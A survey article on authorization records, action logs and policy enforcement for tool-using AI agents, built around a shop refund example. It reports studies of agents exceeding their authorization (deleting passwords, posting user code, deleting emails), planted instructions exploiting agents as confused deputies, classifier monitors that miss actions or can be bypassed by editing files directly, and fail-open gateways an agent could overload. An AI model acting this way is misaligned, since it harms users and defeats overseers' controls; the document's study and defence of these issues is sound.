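# Authorization Records and Action Logs in the Oversight of AI Agents

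## Two kinds of record: what an agent may do and what it did

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and then does it through software tools, such as by sending an email, deleting a file or paying out money. Anyone who oversees an agent can keep two kinds of record about it. An *authorization record* sets out what the agent may do, for whom, with which details and until when. An *action log* lists what the agent did, when, and with what effect. Security engineers and auditors used both kinds long before language models existed. Zhao (2026) observes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the two are easily confused with each other in the case of agents, because an agent often records its own approvals.

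### Anscombe's two lists

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe illustrated the difference between these two kinds of record in section 32 of *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they differ in where the mistake lies when a list doesn't match the purchases. If butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in the buying, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. If the detective writes down butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list. The man's mistake is in the buying whether he wrote his list himself, as an intention, or his wife gave it to him, as an order.

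In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), Michael Thompson describes the contrast by what each person corrects (the detective amends the list, the shopper amends the basket) and uses the now common name for it, "direction of fit". Frost (2012), in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*, thinks the name is misleading because it suggests a single relation that runs in two opposite directions. On Frost's reading, Anscombe was distinguishing two kinds of mistake, one in judgment and one in performance, each with its own standard.

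Frost's reading suits records of agents better. An authorization record works like the shopper's list. If an agent pays a refund that no permission covers, the payment is wrong, and adding a permission afterwards does not correct it. An action log works like the detective's list. If the log records a refund of 40 dollars but the customer received 400, the log is wrong, whether or not the payment was also wrong.

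Permissions and actions conflict only when an agent does something it has no permission to do. An agent that may refund 100 dollars and refunds nothing has broken no rule. A log, however, can be wrong in two ways, by leaving out an action or by including one that never happened. Zhao takes the terms for the two corresponding requirements from an international auditing standard. *Completeness* means that every event has an entry, and *occurrence* means that every entry records an event that happened.

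A permission can also be wrong because it does not match what the supervisor intended, a case Anscombe's story does not cover. If a supervisor means to allow 100 dollars but types 1,000, an agent that pays out 900 dollars has still complied with the record.

### A refund, and the terms it needs

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer its customers. The agent may refund up to 100 dollars on its own. For a larger refund, it needs a supervisor's grant that specifies the order and the amount.

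To pay a refund, the agent makes a *tool call*, a request to act outside the model. The call names a tool (the refund function of the shop's payment system) and supplies its arguments (an order number and a sum). The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the *harness*, carries out the call and returns the result. The harness usually writes the log as well. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen software frameworks for agents and found that only the harness wrote the record in every one.

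The 100-dollar limit is a *policy*, a general rule that a person or program can use to tell whether an action is permitted. The supervisor's permission is a *grant*, issued by someone with the authority to permit a particular action or set of actions. In the common web standard OAuth, as Zhao describes it, a separate authorization server issues each grant, and the agent presents it as a token that is either signed or checked by the receiving service with the authorization server. Policies and grants together make up the authorization record.

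*Scope* is the set of actions that the person who gave the task authorized, whether or not anybody wrote them down. If a manager asks the agent to settle complaints about late parcels, a 60-dollar refund for a parcel that came on time is outside the scope, even though the 100-dollar policy allows it.

Many systems also keep a *decision record*, which falls between permission and action. It is written by a policy engine, a program that checks each tool call against the policy before the call runs. A decision record looks like a log entry because it lists a time, an agent and an action, but the action may never have happened. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured how often decision records and actions fail to match when parts of such a system crash, freeze or lose their connection. Across 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client had a record. But 287 requests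 had a recorded decision and never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client's two-second deadline. A client that refuses to act without a timely answer would have run none of those calls. Shaw concludes that an auditor cannot treat a recorded decision as proof that the action ran.

Here is a grant for one large refund in the shop, with invented values.

| Field in the authorization record | Entry | Purpose |
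|---|---|---|
| Grant number | G-118 | Lets other records refer to this grant |
| Issued by | D. Marsh, supervisor | Names a person entitled to permit refunds above 100 dollars |
| Issued to | Support agent | Keeps other agents from using it |
| Action | Refund | Excludes, for example, a change of delivery address |
| Order | 5527 | Ties the permission to one purchase |
| Amount | 240 dollars | Fixes the sum |
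| Number of uses | One | Rules out a second payment |
| Valid | 2 November 2026, 14:05 to 18:00 | Ends the permission if the agent does not use it |

Six minutes after Marsh issued the grant, the agent paid the refund, and the harness wrote this entry.

| Field in the action log | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | L-80412 | Fixes the entry's place in the log |
| Time | 2 November 2026, 14:11:37 | Dates the action |
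| Writer | Harness | Tells a reader whose account this is |
| Actor and source | Support agent, on customer ticket 9034 | Links the action to an agent and a task |
| Place | Live payment system | Separates a real payment from a test |
| Tool call | Refund, order 5527, 240 dollars | Gives the action with its arguments |
| Outcome | Accepted, payment reference P-3391 | Separates a payment from a failed attempt |
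| Grant cited | G-118 | Points to the permission the agent relied on |

Marsh could fill in every field of the grant before any money moved, but nobody could know the time or outcome to put in the log entry until the refund had gone through. The log entry, L-80412, also leaves out some of the context, such as what the customer wrote on ticket 9034. *Auditable Agents* (2026) defines each entry in an audit record as a partial observation of one or more steps of a run.

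Most of the log's fields follow a standard list. The security control AU-3, from the catalogue of the US standards institute NIST, requires a log entry to establish the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identities involved, as Tarleton State University's *AU-3* sets out. The list does not include permission, so the last field in the table is an addition. It shows only that the harness wrote "G-118" there. To confirm that a grant with that number exists and covers this order and this sum, a reader has to check the supervisor's records.

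### Why neither record yields the other

Someone who has only the grant knows that the agent was allowed to refund 240 dollars on order 5527 that afternoon, but not whether it did. The agent may have crashed at 14:06, or the customer may have changed her mind. Zhao makes the same point about an agent's whole configuration, which can show what the agent could do. Finding out what it did requires the record of a run.

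A record of an action does not establish that the action was permitted, though readers are more tempted to make this inference because a payment that went through looks like one that somebody allowed. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, say that financial logs usually record "payment executed" with no clear link to an approval, which makes it difficult to verify whether anyone properly authorized the payment. Adding a field with the word "permitted" would help only a little. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), authority is valid at the moment of use only if someone granted it, nobody has revoked it, the action falls within it and it has not lapsed. A bare log records that the authority was used, but not whether any of these conditions held. If Marsh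 had withdrawn G-118 at 14:08, a harness that had not received notice of the withdrawal would have written the same entry at 14:11.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) also concludes that tools that reconstruct events afterwards cannot show what the system should have blocked, because that depends on a rule and the tools record only events. Fatmi's company develops software that checks actions before they run, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but this step of the argument does not depend on the product.

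Language models can mistake an agent's own log lines for evidence of permission. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports an experiment on agents whose memory includes notes of who has permitted what. For three rounds, the researchers wrote the agent's own log lines back into the history from which a model composed that memory. In a control, they added neutral text instead. With the log lines, the model created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own lines, compared with 4 in the control. The model had typically misread an escalation, a refusal or an order as a grant of permission.

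Most of the damage was to legitimate work, so an overseer who watched only for forbidden actions would have missed it. Unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, but by the third round the agents' rate of legitimate action was 14.3 points below the control. In the cybersecurity tasks, the final memories also held fewer genuine grants (4.4 per chain of requests, compared with 5.8), though the researchers did not establish which log lines had caused that loss. Writing the actions back only once had no effect.

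### Where the division comes from

James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) proposed detecting misuse with audit data that a customer's computers already collected, mostly as a by-product of billing. The system would work out what was normal for each user, such as their working hours, the files and programs they used and the volume of data they read, and report departures from it.

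The report sorted threats by what the person using the computer was allowed to do. An outsider is not allowed to use the computer at all. An insider may be allowed to use the computer but not a particular file. In the third case, which the report called misfeasance, a user is allowed to use both and misuses them. Access controls let this user through, as they should. The report therefore expected better access controls to make audit trails more necessary, since trails would be virtually the only means of finding actions that are "authorized but excessive". In the shop, forty refunds of 99 dollars in one afternoon would be an example, because the policy allows each refund and only the log shows that there were forty.

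Anderson's firm acknowledged the limits. A user who printed a few cartoon calendars or read two records too many would never stand out statistically. Programmers who could reach database files directly often left no trace in the application's logs. A user who had seized control of the machine could switch off the recording altogether, and the report called such a user "the little man who isn't there". The firm suggested giving each major component of a machine its own independent audit trail, so that an intruder would have to subvert all of them. It acknowledged that this would mean more work for whoever read the trails.

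Butler Lampson's 2004 paper *Computer Security in the Real World* gives the standard statement of this division. Lampson calls three mechanisms the gold standard of security. Authentication establishes who is making a request, authorization determines whom the system trusts to do which operations, and auditing lets people work out later what happened and why. In his scheme, a program called a guard sits in front of the protected resource and decides on each request. Auditing covers the guard's decisions, so strictly, the audit trail consists of decision records. For the refund, it would show that the guard approved the request, but checking whether the 240 dollars reached the customer would require another source.

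Lampson also noticed why errors in permissions last. People complain at once when they have too little access to do their work, but nobody notices too much access until there is an audit or an obvious attack. If the shop's limit were set to 10 dollars by mistake, staff would hear about it within the hour, while a limit of 1,000 dollars could go unnoticed for months.

The word "audit" has two meanings in this literature. *A Model of Security Monitoring* (Bishop, 1989) distinguishes *logging*, which is recording information, from *auditing*, which is analysing it. For example, a shop that records every refund but never reviews the records is logging without auditing.

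### Three questions for an overseer

Current designs for agent systems differ widely in how closely they link records of permission to records of action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends log entries that include the authority behind an action and the policy decision, along with the tool's inputs and outputs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) goes further and makes one sealed "evidence record" the unit of audit. This record contains the decision, the policy clauses behind it and a report from each enforcing component on whether it carried out its instruction. Kühlewind and Birkholz have the user, the agent and the outside service each write separate records, linked by shared identifiers.

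Choosing among such designs requires knowing which failures each kind of record catches on its own, and which failures an operator can hide by merging the records or filling in one from the other. The harness would do the latter if it marked every completed refund "authorized". The remaining question is whether separate fields in one file keep the records far enough apart, or whether the grant and the log entry need different writers.

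## How permission is written down, and where it is silent

Marsh's grant covers one refund, and the 100-dollar policy covers one kind of action by one agent. A shop with several agents, dozens of employees and many kinds of data has to write its permissions in a more general form.

### Tables, roles and attributes

Butler Lampson described the classic form, the access matrix, in *Protection* (1971). It is a table with a row for each party that can act and a column for each thing it can act on. Each cell lists the kinds of access that party has to that thing. The shop's matrix might begin like this:

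| | Order records | Refund function | Delivery addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| D. Marsh, supervisor | Read, change | Call, owner | Read, change |
| Support agent | Read | Call | Read |
| Warehouse program | Read | | Read |

In Lampson's scheme, the right to give permissions is itself an entry. Marsh is an owner of the refund function, so she may add entries to the function's column for other people and programs. The support agent may call the function but has no entry letting it pass this access on.

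Most cells of a large matrix are empty, so systems usually store it in pieces. An *access control list* stores one column, listing everyone who may use a particular file or function. A *capability list* stores one row, listing everything a particular program may use.

Two later forms require less writing. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* explains, role-based access control assigns permissions to roles, while attribute-based access control bases them on attributes of the party, the thing, the action and the circumstances. With roles, the shop can write the permissions of support staff once and then add people to the role. The 100-dollar limit needs attributes because it depends on the amount, which a cell containing only "call" cannot hold.

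### Tokens that name both the agent and the user

Each row of the matrix belongs to one party, but an agent's request usually involves both the agent and the person it acts for. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) warns that services often cannot tell the two apart. If the support agent logs in with Marsh's password and issues a refund, the payment system records that Marsh issued it.

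South wants delegation to replace this kind of impersonation, so that an agent proves what the user has delegated to it and stays identifiable as a separate party. OAuth tokens can carry this information in named entries called claims. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, extends OAuth to cover both impersonation and delegation. In a delegation token, the "sub" claim (for subject) names the user and the "act" claim (for actor) names the agent. A token for the large refund could have Marsh under "sub" and the support agent under "act".

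If the support agent hands the job to a second agent, the next token can hold one "act" claim inside another, forming a chain of actors. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating this chain from one exchange to the next, and they propose six formats for it. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds no consistent way to represent the actor across different kinds of token or to mark what kind of entity it is. So an auditor who finds three nested names in a token can't assume that every service along the way checked them.

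### What the AIMS draft requires and leaves out

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines existing standards into a model called an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. By September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's status page.

In the July revision, every agent must have exactly one identifier and a credential with an expiry time. The language model must never have access to the credentials, so that nobody can trick it into using or revealing them. The access token identifies the agent in the "client_id" claim, not in "act", and identifies the user or system the agent acts for in "sub". Other claims include "aud", for the service that should accept the token, and "scope".

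OAuth's "scope" claim is usually a short label, and it can permit much more than a task requires. A token labelled "refunds" might let the agent refund any order. According to IETF (2026), access tokens typically permit more than a single transaction needs. The text also describes *transaction tokens* for calls between the parts of a service. Each token works for only one transaction and stops working if someone changes details such as the amount. Grant G-118, which specifies an order number and 240 dollars, is about as narrow as a transaction token.

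The draft also lists seven items that every audit event must record. The right-hand column shows invented values for the refund on order 5527.

| Required item | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|
| Authenticated identifier of the agent | Support agent |
| User or system it acts for, if any | D. Marsh |
| Resource or tool | Payment system |
| Action requested, and the authorization decision | Refund of 240 dollars, allowed |
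| Time, and a number linking related events | 2 November 2026, 14:11:37, request 7716 |
| Security state that influenced the decision | Agent software passed its check |
| Revocations or other remedies, and their cause | None |

An event with these seven items is a decision record, because the list does not include the outcome. The list also omits the grant's number and limits, and the task the user set. The IETF draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz describes a similar gap in existing audit mechanisms, which often record isolated events but don't consistently represent delegation, the user's intent or changes in authorization.

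Kasselman and colleagues deliberately set no format for the policy itself, because policies depend too much on local rules and risks. They ask only that it be versioned, reviewable and open to consistent evaluation, and they leave the criteria for compliance to each organization. According to a separate IETF draft on authorization evidence, AIMS also defines no signed record of the authorization decision. Two organizations could therefore both follow AIMS and produce records that no single program could compare.

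### Permission in ordinary language

Much of what an agent may do is not recorded in any of these forms, because the user just tells it what to do. South notes that clicking a button or filling in a form is a clear, auditable sign of what a person wants. But when someone forwards a long email thread with a short instruction, the agent has to work out how much authority that person meant to give it. A manager who tells the support agent to settle the complaints about late parcels has probably authorized it to read the delivery records, but it is less clear whether she has authorized it to offer vouchers.

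*Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes PAuth, a system that derives permissions from the wording of the task. It allows the operations that the task implies and asks the user about any other call. The researchers test it on 100 user tasks and 634 adversarial calls. They took the task descriptions from a benchmark on planted instructions, and first had to clean up some where the agent's whole task was to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The wording of such a task gives almost no information about what the user permits, because whoever wrote the file decides what the agent will do.

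### When no entry covers the action

Suppose the support agent tries to send a customer a 20-dollar voucher as an apology, and nobody at the shop has written anything about vouchers. A *default deny* system refuses every action that no entry permits, so it would block the voucher. A *default allow* system lets through every action that no entry forbids, so it would allow it. The access matrix is default deny, because an empty cell gives no access.

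Saltzer and Schroeder argued for default deny in 1975. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes their principle that "the default situation is lack of access". One of their reasons is that a forgotten entry under default deny leaves too little access, which people report, whereas under default allow it leaves too much, which they rarely notice. Lampson later described this difference in what people report and notice.

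According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, coding agents routinely invert the principle. Once installed, they inherit access to files, credentials and the network without a separate entry for each use. Permission schemes for ordinary users can have the same gap. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, using policies built on four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. Five actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

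The philosopher G. H. von Wright distinguished two senses of "permitted" in *Norm and Action* (1963) that correspond to the two defaults. An act is *weakly* permitted if it is merely not forbidden. It is *strongly* permitted if, in addition, the authority has considered the act and decided to permit it. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin made the distinction more exact in *Normative Systems* (1971) by defining both senses relative to a set of norms:

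- An action is strongly permitted if a permission for it follows from the set.
- An action is weakly permitted if no prohibition of it follows from the set.

Applied to an authorization record, these definitions give four cases.

| What follows from the record | Strongly permitted | Weakly permitted |
|---|---|---|
| A permission | Yes | Yes |
| A prohibition | No | No |
| Neither | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | No |

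The voucher belongs in the third row. An auditor who requires strong permission will report a violation, and one who accepts weak permission will not, although both have the same record and log. The fourth row applies when a record contradicts itself, for example if one policy permits vouchers and another bans gifts to customers. Many policy languages resolve such conflicts in favor of the prohibition.

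Alchourrón and Bulygin used the distinction to examine the legal maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. In the weak sense of "permitted", the maxim is true by definition and therefore uninformative. In the strong sense, it means that the norms have no gaps, which is often false. An operator who defends the voucher by saying that nothing prohibited it has shown only that nobody wrote a prohibition.

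The shop can close the gap by adding a rule such as "the agent may do nothing that this record does not permit". This moves the voucher from the third row to the second. Without such a rule, an auditor has to choose a default, and the result of the audit depends on her choice.

### What an agent can do and what it is entitled to do

A missing entry rarely stops an agent from acting, because most programs run with *ambient authority*. When a program opens a file on an ordinary computer, it supplies only the file's name and the operation, and the operating system checks whose account the program is running under. The program does not have to present a permission for that specific file, so it can open any file the user could open, for any purpose.

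Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a company that lost billing data because of a permission it had given its compiler, a program that translates other programs. The company let the compiler write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the billing file's name. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write in that directory and let the debugging output overwrite the billing data.

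The user had no right to change the billing file. The compiler had that right, but only for the company's purposes, and it could not indicate whether it was using the company's authority or the user's. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a file reference that includes permission to use the file. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing file.

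An agent is in the compiler's position whenever its harness holds one credential for many tasks. If a customer writes on a ticket that the agent should also refund a friend's order, the agent can issue that refund, and the payment system receives a valid credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats such planted instructions as a variant of the confused deputy, in which the agent uses the user's authority to follow untrusted text. A reviewer therefore checks whether the right person authorized this particular action, because a valid credential doesn't show that.

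### How often agents overstep

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthorizationBench, a benchmark on the difference between what an agent can do and what it is permitted to do. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Each task has an instruction, criteria for completing it, and a list of unauthorized actions. In one, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps by posting the user's code there. The test environment does not block unauthorized actions, but every task can be completed without them, and a simulated user answers if the agent asks.

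Across four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Rates for the 24 combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.1% at high effort, 19.3% at low). Ordinary pressures in a task led to more overstepping than malicious instructions did (23.5% against 17.6%). These rates count only actions the researchers had listed, so they exclude any other overstepping.

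In matched tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the action caused direct harm and in 20.8% where it did not, so a test that checked only for damage would have missed many of these cases. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks an agent only to suggest emails for deletion, but the agent deletes some itself, all of them promotions.

### What happens when someone removes the boundary

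In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written boundary changes what agents do. Their benchmark, OverEager-Gen, gives coding agents harmless tasks in which they could go too far. In one task, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agent products tested on this task deleted the passwords.

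The main comparison used two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that only one prompt included a block headed "Scope of consent". With the agent product Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, removing the block raised the share of runs with an out-of-scope action from 0.0% to 17.1%, or 13 of the 76 scenarios. The share rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

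The two versions differ only in the block, so the comparison is good evidence that the block's text caused the difference in these scenarios. The size of the effect is much less certain. Qu and colleagues picked the 76 scenarios by hand and describe the increase as an upper bound. When they also varied four other features of the scenarios, the effect for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. The rate for MiniMax-M2.7 without the block was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another.

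In the full benchmark of 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the software around the model mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, a framework that asks the user before it continues. In a sample of 50 runs, the scoring rules flagged every violation that human reviewers found, but about a quarter of their flags were false alarms, all from one type of scenario.

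OpenHands ranked as the most careful framework in the earlier test, but that does not show that it keeps agents within scope. In a follow-up, *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 harmless tasks and found overstepping in 19.51% of them. OpenHands with the model GLM-5 had the highest rate of any combination, 57.20%. SNARE steers its runs toward the scenarios that most often cause overstepping, and it uses partly different models and scoring rules, so its rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

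### Judging permission and acting on it

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests how models interpret a missing permission. It has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differ in a single feature. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting after the user has asked either for that or only for a list of calendar conflicts.

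When the instruction no longer asked for the action, all ten models' willingness to act fell by 78.3 to 100 percentage points. Three computer science students who labelled the same scenarios were more lenient. Their share of votes for acting fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, and in 8 of the 12 pairs of this kind the majority still thought the agent should go ahead. In von Wright's terms, the models required strong permission, while the students often accepted weak permission. An overseer who wants the stricter reading should not assume her colleagues share it.

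The models were less strict when they had to do the work themselves. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, and every model stopped to ask less often than it had when judging. For one of them the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The models could not see the proposed action in this version, so some of the difference may be because they chose a different one. Even so, a model's judgment about whether it may take an action is clearly a poor guide to whether it will stop and ask.

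Explicit rules removed most of the difficulty. Pochampally tested three models on cases where a written policy determined the right decision. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives each type of decision equal weight, was between 97.3% and 100%.

### Whether to write the scope out in full

The results with explicit rules and the comparison on 76 scenarios both favour writing scope down. Qu and colleagues, however, conclude from their own comparison that the consent block is a flaw in a benchmark, because it lets an agent match its actions against the text without working out the boundary. For a shop, this is an advantage as long as the text covers the case. When the text omits an action, the agent has to infer the boundary again, and nobody can list every such action in advance. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only where someone can list the boundaries before the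 run.

Whoever writes a full list must also know what the task requires. More than one set of permissions can satisfy the usual advice to grant the least privilege that suffices. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks had more than one minimal grant, and the alternatives always authorized different operations. The figure for Google was 3.2%. Risk ratings don't settle the choice either, since Microsoft assigns the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints and one that reaches 355.

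Letting the agent write its own policy has problems too. AuthBench, by Yan and colleagues (2026), tests how well coding agents write least-privilege policies for their own file access. Pochampally explains that it scores each policy on whether it permits enough for the task and whether it permits too much. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), leading models made both mistakes, withholding access the task needed and granting access it did not. Excess access is especially hard to catch here because the agent wrote the policy itself, so checking the log against that policy later would show no violation.

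Broad rules have a different limit. In the study of the scripted day, 11 of the 18 actions were necessary for the user's goals and 7 went beyond them. Spending, sending and deleting each included actions of both kinds, so a rule that allowed or blocked a whole category would have been wrong about some actions. Finer rules would separate the two kinds, but the user would have to foresee, for example, that an agent planning an airport trip might telephone the airport.

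The evidence supports writing out the most important limits and adding a rule for everything else. For the shop, the record could set limits on refunds, address changes and vouchers, and require the agent to ask Marsh before taking any other action that changes something. Zhang and colleagues found that agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. This is only a correlation, and more careful agents may simply have asked more often. Marsh would also have to answer each request. South expects users to face thousands of such requests as agents multiply and to start approving them by reflex, which would make each approval weaker evidence that anyone had considered the action.

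## Enforcing permission before an action runs

Marsh's grant and the 100-dollar policy have an effect only if a program checks each refund against them before the money moves, and the agent cannot bypass that program.

### The reference monitor

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the conditions for such a program eight years before his firm's report on audit trails. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine and did nothing against a legitimate user who could write programs on it.

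The study proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt to use a program, a file or a device against a list of what the user may do. The list can take the form of an access matrix like the shop's. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Without complete testing, nobody could know that the checks work in every case. Because the mechanism must always run, Anderson concluded that any programs exempt from the checks become part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test.

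The operating system GCOS III failed on all three counts. The hardware confined each user's program to its own part of memory, but the program called on GCOS for input and output, and most of GCOS ran with that confinement switched off. GCOS itself didn't qualify as the monitor, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to test completely, and several teams hired to attack it had succeeded.

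If an agent's harness holds the payment credential and consults a policy engine before only some calls, all of the harness's code becomes part of the monitor. The monitor is not tamper-proof if the agent can edit the policy file. If a second language model decides which calls are safe, nobody can test that model completely.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* collects figures on this last arrangement from Claude Code's "auto mode", in which classifier models approve or block actions. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 overeager actions. Outside testers found a miss rate as high as 81%, and 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope. Even a more accurate classifier couldn't block an action it never examines. For example, an agent can sometimes edit a file directly to get the same result as a command that the classifier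 would have stopped.

The paper's own approach is to train the agent to use less authority. On tasks held out from training, the share of runs in which a small model used more authority than the task needed fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, or 23 of 2,896 runs. The researchers conclude that such training does not replace permission checks and sandboxes.

### Complete mediation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder generalized the condition that the monitor always runs into the principle of *complete mediation*: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request.

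They were wary of systems that save time by reusing earlier decisions. Suppose the policy engine approves the use of G-118 at 14:06 and stores the decision, and Marsh withdraws the grant at 14:08. If the engine reuses the stored decision at 14:11, it will allow the refund. The shop can avoid this by checking the grant each time or by deleting stored decisions whenever a grant changes.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies complete mediation to each tool call, so that a broad credential issued at the start of a task does not automatically authorize every later request. Most systems have not been this strict. Smith's *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012) found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while complete mediation and simplicity had "failed to thrive".

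### One refund through a policy engine

Suppose the shop puts a gateway between the harness and the payment system, and the gateway queries a policy engine. In standard access-control terms, the gateway is a *policy enforcement point* and the engine is a *policy decision point*. The engine permits a refund if the amount is at most 100 dollars, or if a valid, unused grant names the same agent, order and amount.

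The refund on order 5527 then goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a call for a refund of 240 dollars, citing G-118. The gateway intercepts the call and sends a query to the engine.
2. The engine verifies the agent's token, which identifies the support agent and the person it acts for, Marsh.
3. It looks up G-118 in the supervisor's records. It does not rely on the agent's description of the grant.
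4. It evaluates the rule. The amount is above 100 dollars, so it checks that Marsh was entitled to issue the grant, that the agent, order and amount match, and that nobody has used or withdrawn the grant.
5. It returns "permit" or "deny" to the gateway and writes a decision record.
6. The gateway forwards the call with exactly the arguments that the engine checked, or returns a refusal to the harness. After a refusal, the agent can try something else, such as asking Marsh.

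The engine also has to mark G-118 as used. If it does so only after the payment succeeds, two identical calls sent at the same time could both pass. If it does so when it returns "permit" and the payment then fails, the agent can't retry. A common solution is to reserve the grant before attempting the payment and release it only if the payment system confirms that no money moved.

The same rule gives these answers to other requests:

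| Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 260 dollars on order 5527, citing G-118 | Deny | The amount differs from the grant |
| A second 240 dollars on order 5527, citing G-118 | Deny | The grant allows one use |
| 80 dollars on order 5530, three times | Permit each time | Each refund is below 100 dollars |
| 60 dollars for a parcel that came on time | Permit | The rule has no condition about delivery |

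The engine applied the rule correctly in all four cases, but the shop would probably object to the last two. The shop could prevent the repeated refunds by limiting the total refunded for each order, and it could prevent the refund for the parcel that arrived on time by having the engine look up the delivery date. The engine can enforce a condition only if someone has written it into the rule and supplied the data needed to check it.

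The permission check would also need to account for why the agent made the call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes a record of who passed authority to whom from a record of where the content behind an action came from, and argues that the decision to allow an action should use both. The six steps use only the record of authority, so they would allow a small refund prompted by a planted instruction.

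### When the engine does not answer

If the engine has crashed, the gateway gets no answer to its query. A *fail-closed* gateway then refuses the call, while a *fail-open* gateway lets it run. An answer that arrives after the gateway's deadline has the same effect as no answer, as with the late decisions in Shaw's tests.

This setting is separate from the choice between default deny and default allow, which concerns actions that the record does not cover. A shop could combine a default-deny policy with a fail-open gateway. The gateway would then block vouchers while the engine was running and let them through whenever the engine was down.

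Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for default deny applies here too, because people report refusals quickly. If the engine fails behind a fail-open gateway, customers still get their refunds, so nobody complains. The shop may find out only when someone looks for payments without a matching decision record.

Anyone who can overload the engine can stop all refunds if the gateway fails closed, but can switch off the policy if it fails open. With a fail-open gateway, even an agent stuck in a loop could overload the engine with queries and so remove its own limits.

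The shop can use different settings for different tools. It could fail open for lookups of its public opening hours and fail closed for refunds. Requests to read customers' addresses should also fail closed, because the shop can't undo a disclosure.

### A sandbox as a coarse authorization record

A *sandbox* confines a program to certain files, network addresses and other resources. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes an early form, in which a tool edited a program before it ran, adding instructions that stopped it from reaching memory outside its own area. Operators often run an agent's commands in a container, which gives those commands their own restricted view of a computer.

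The configuration of a sandbox is an authorization record, because someone writes it in advance and it determines what the agent may do. This one, with invented settings, could belong to the support agent:

| Setting | Allowed | What this also permits |
|---|---|---|
| Files it may read | Order records, returns policy | Reading the orders of customers who have not complained |
| Files it may change | Drafts folder | Deleting a colleague's draft |
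| Network addresses | Payment system, mail server | A refund of any size, or an email to anyone |

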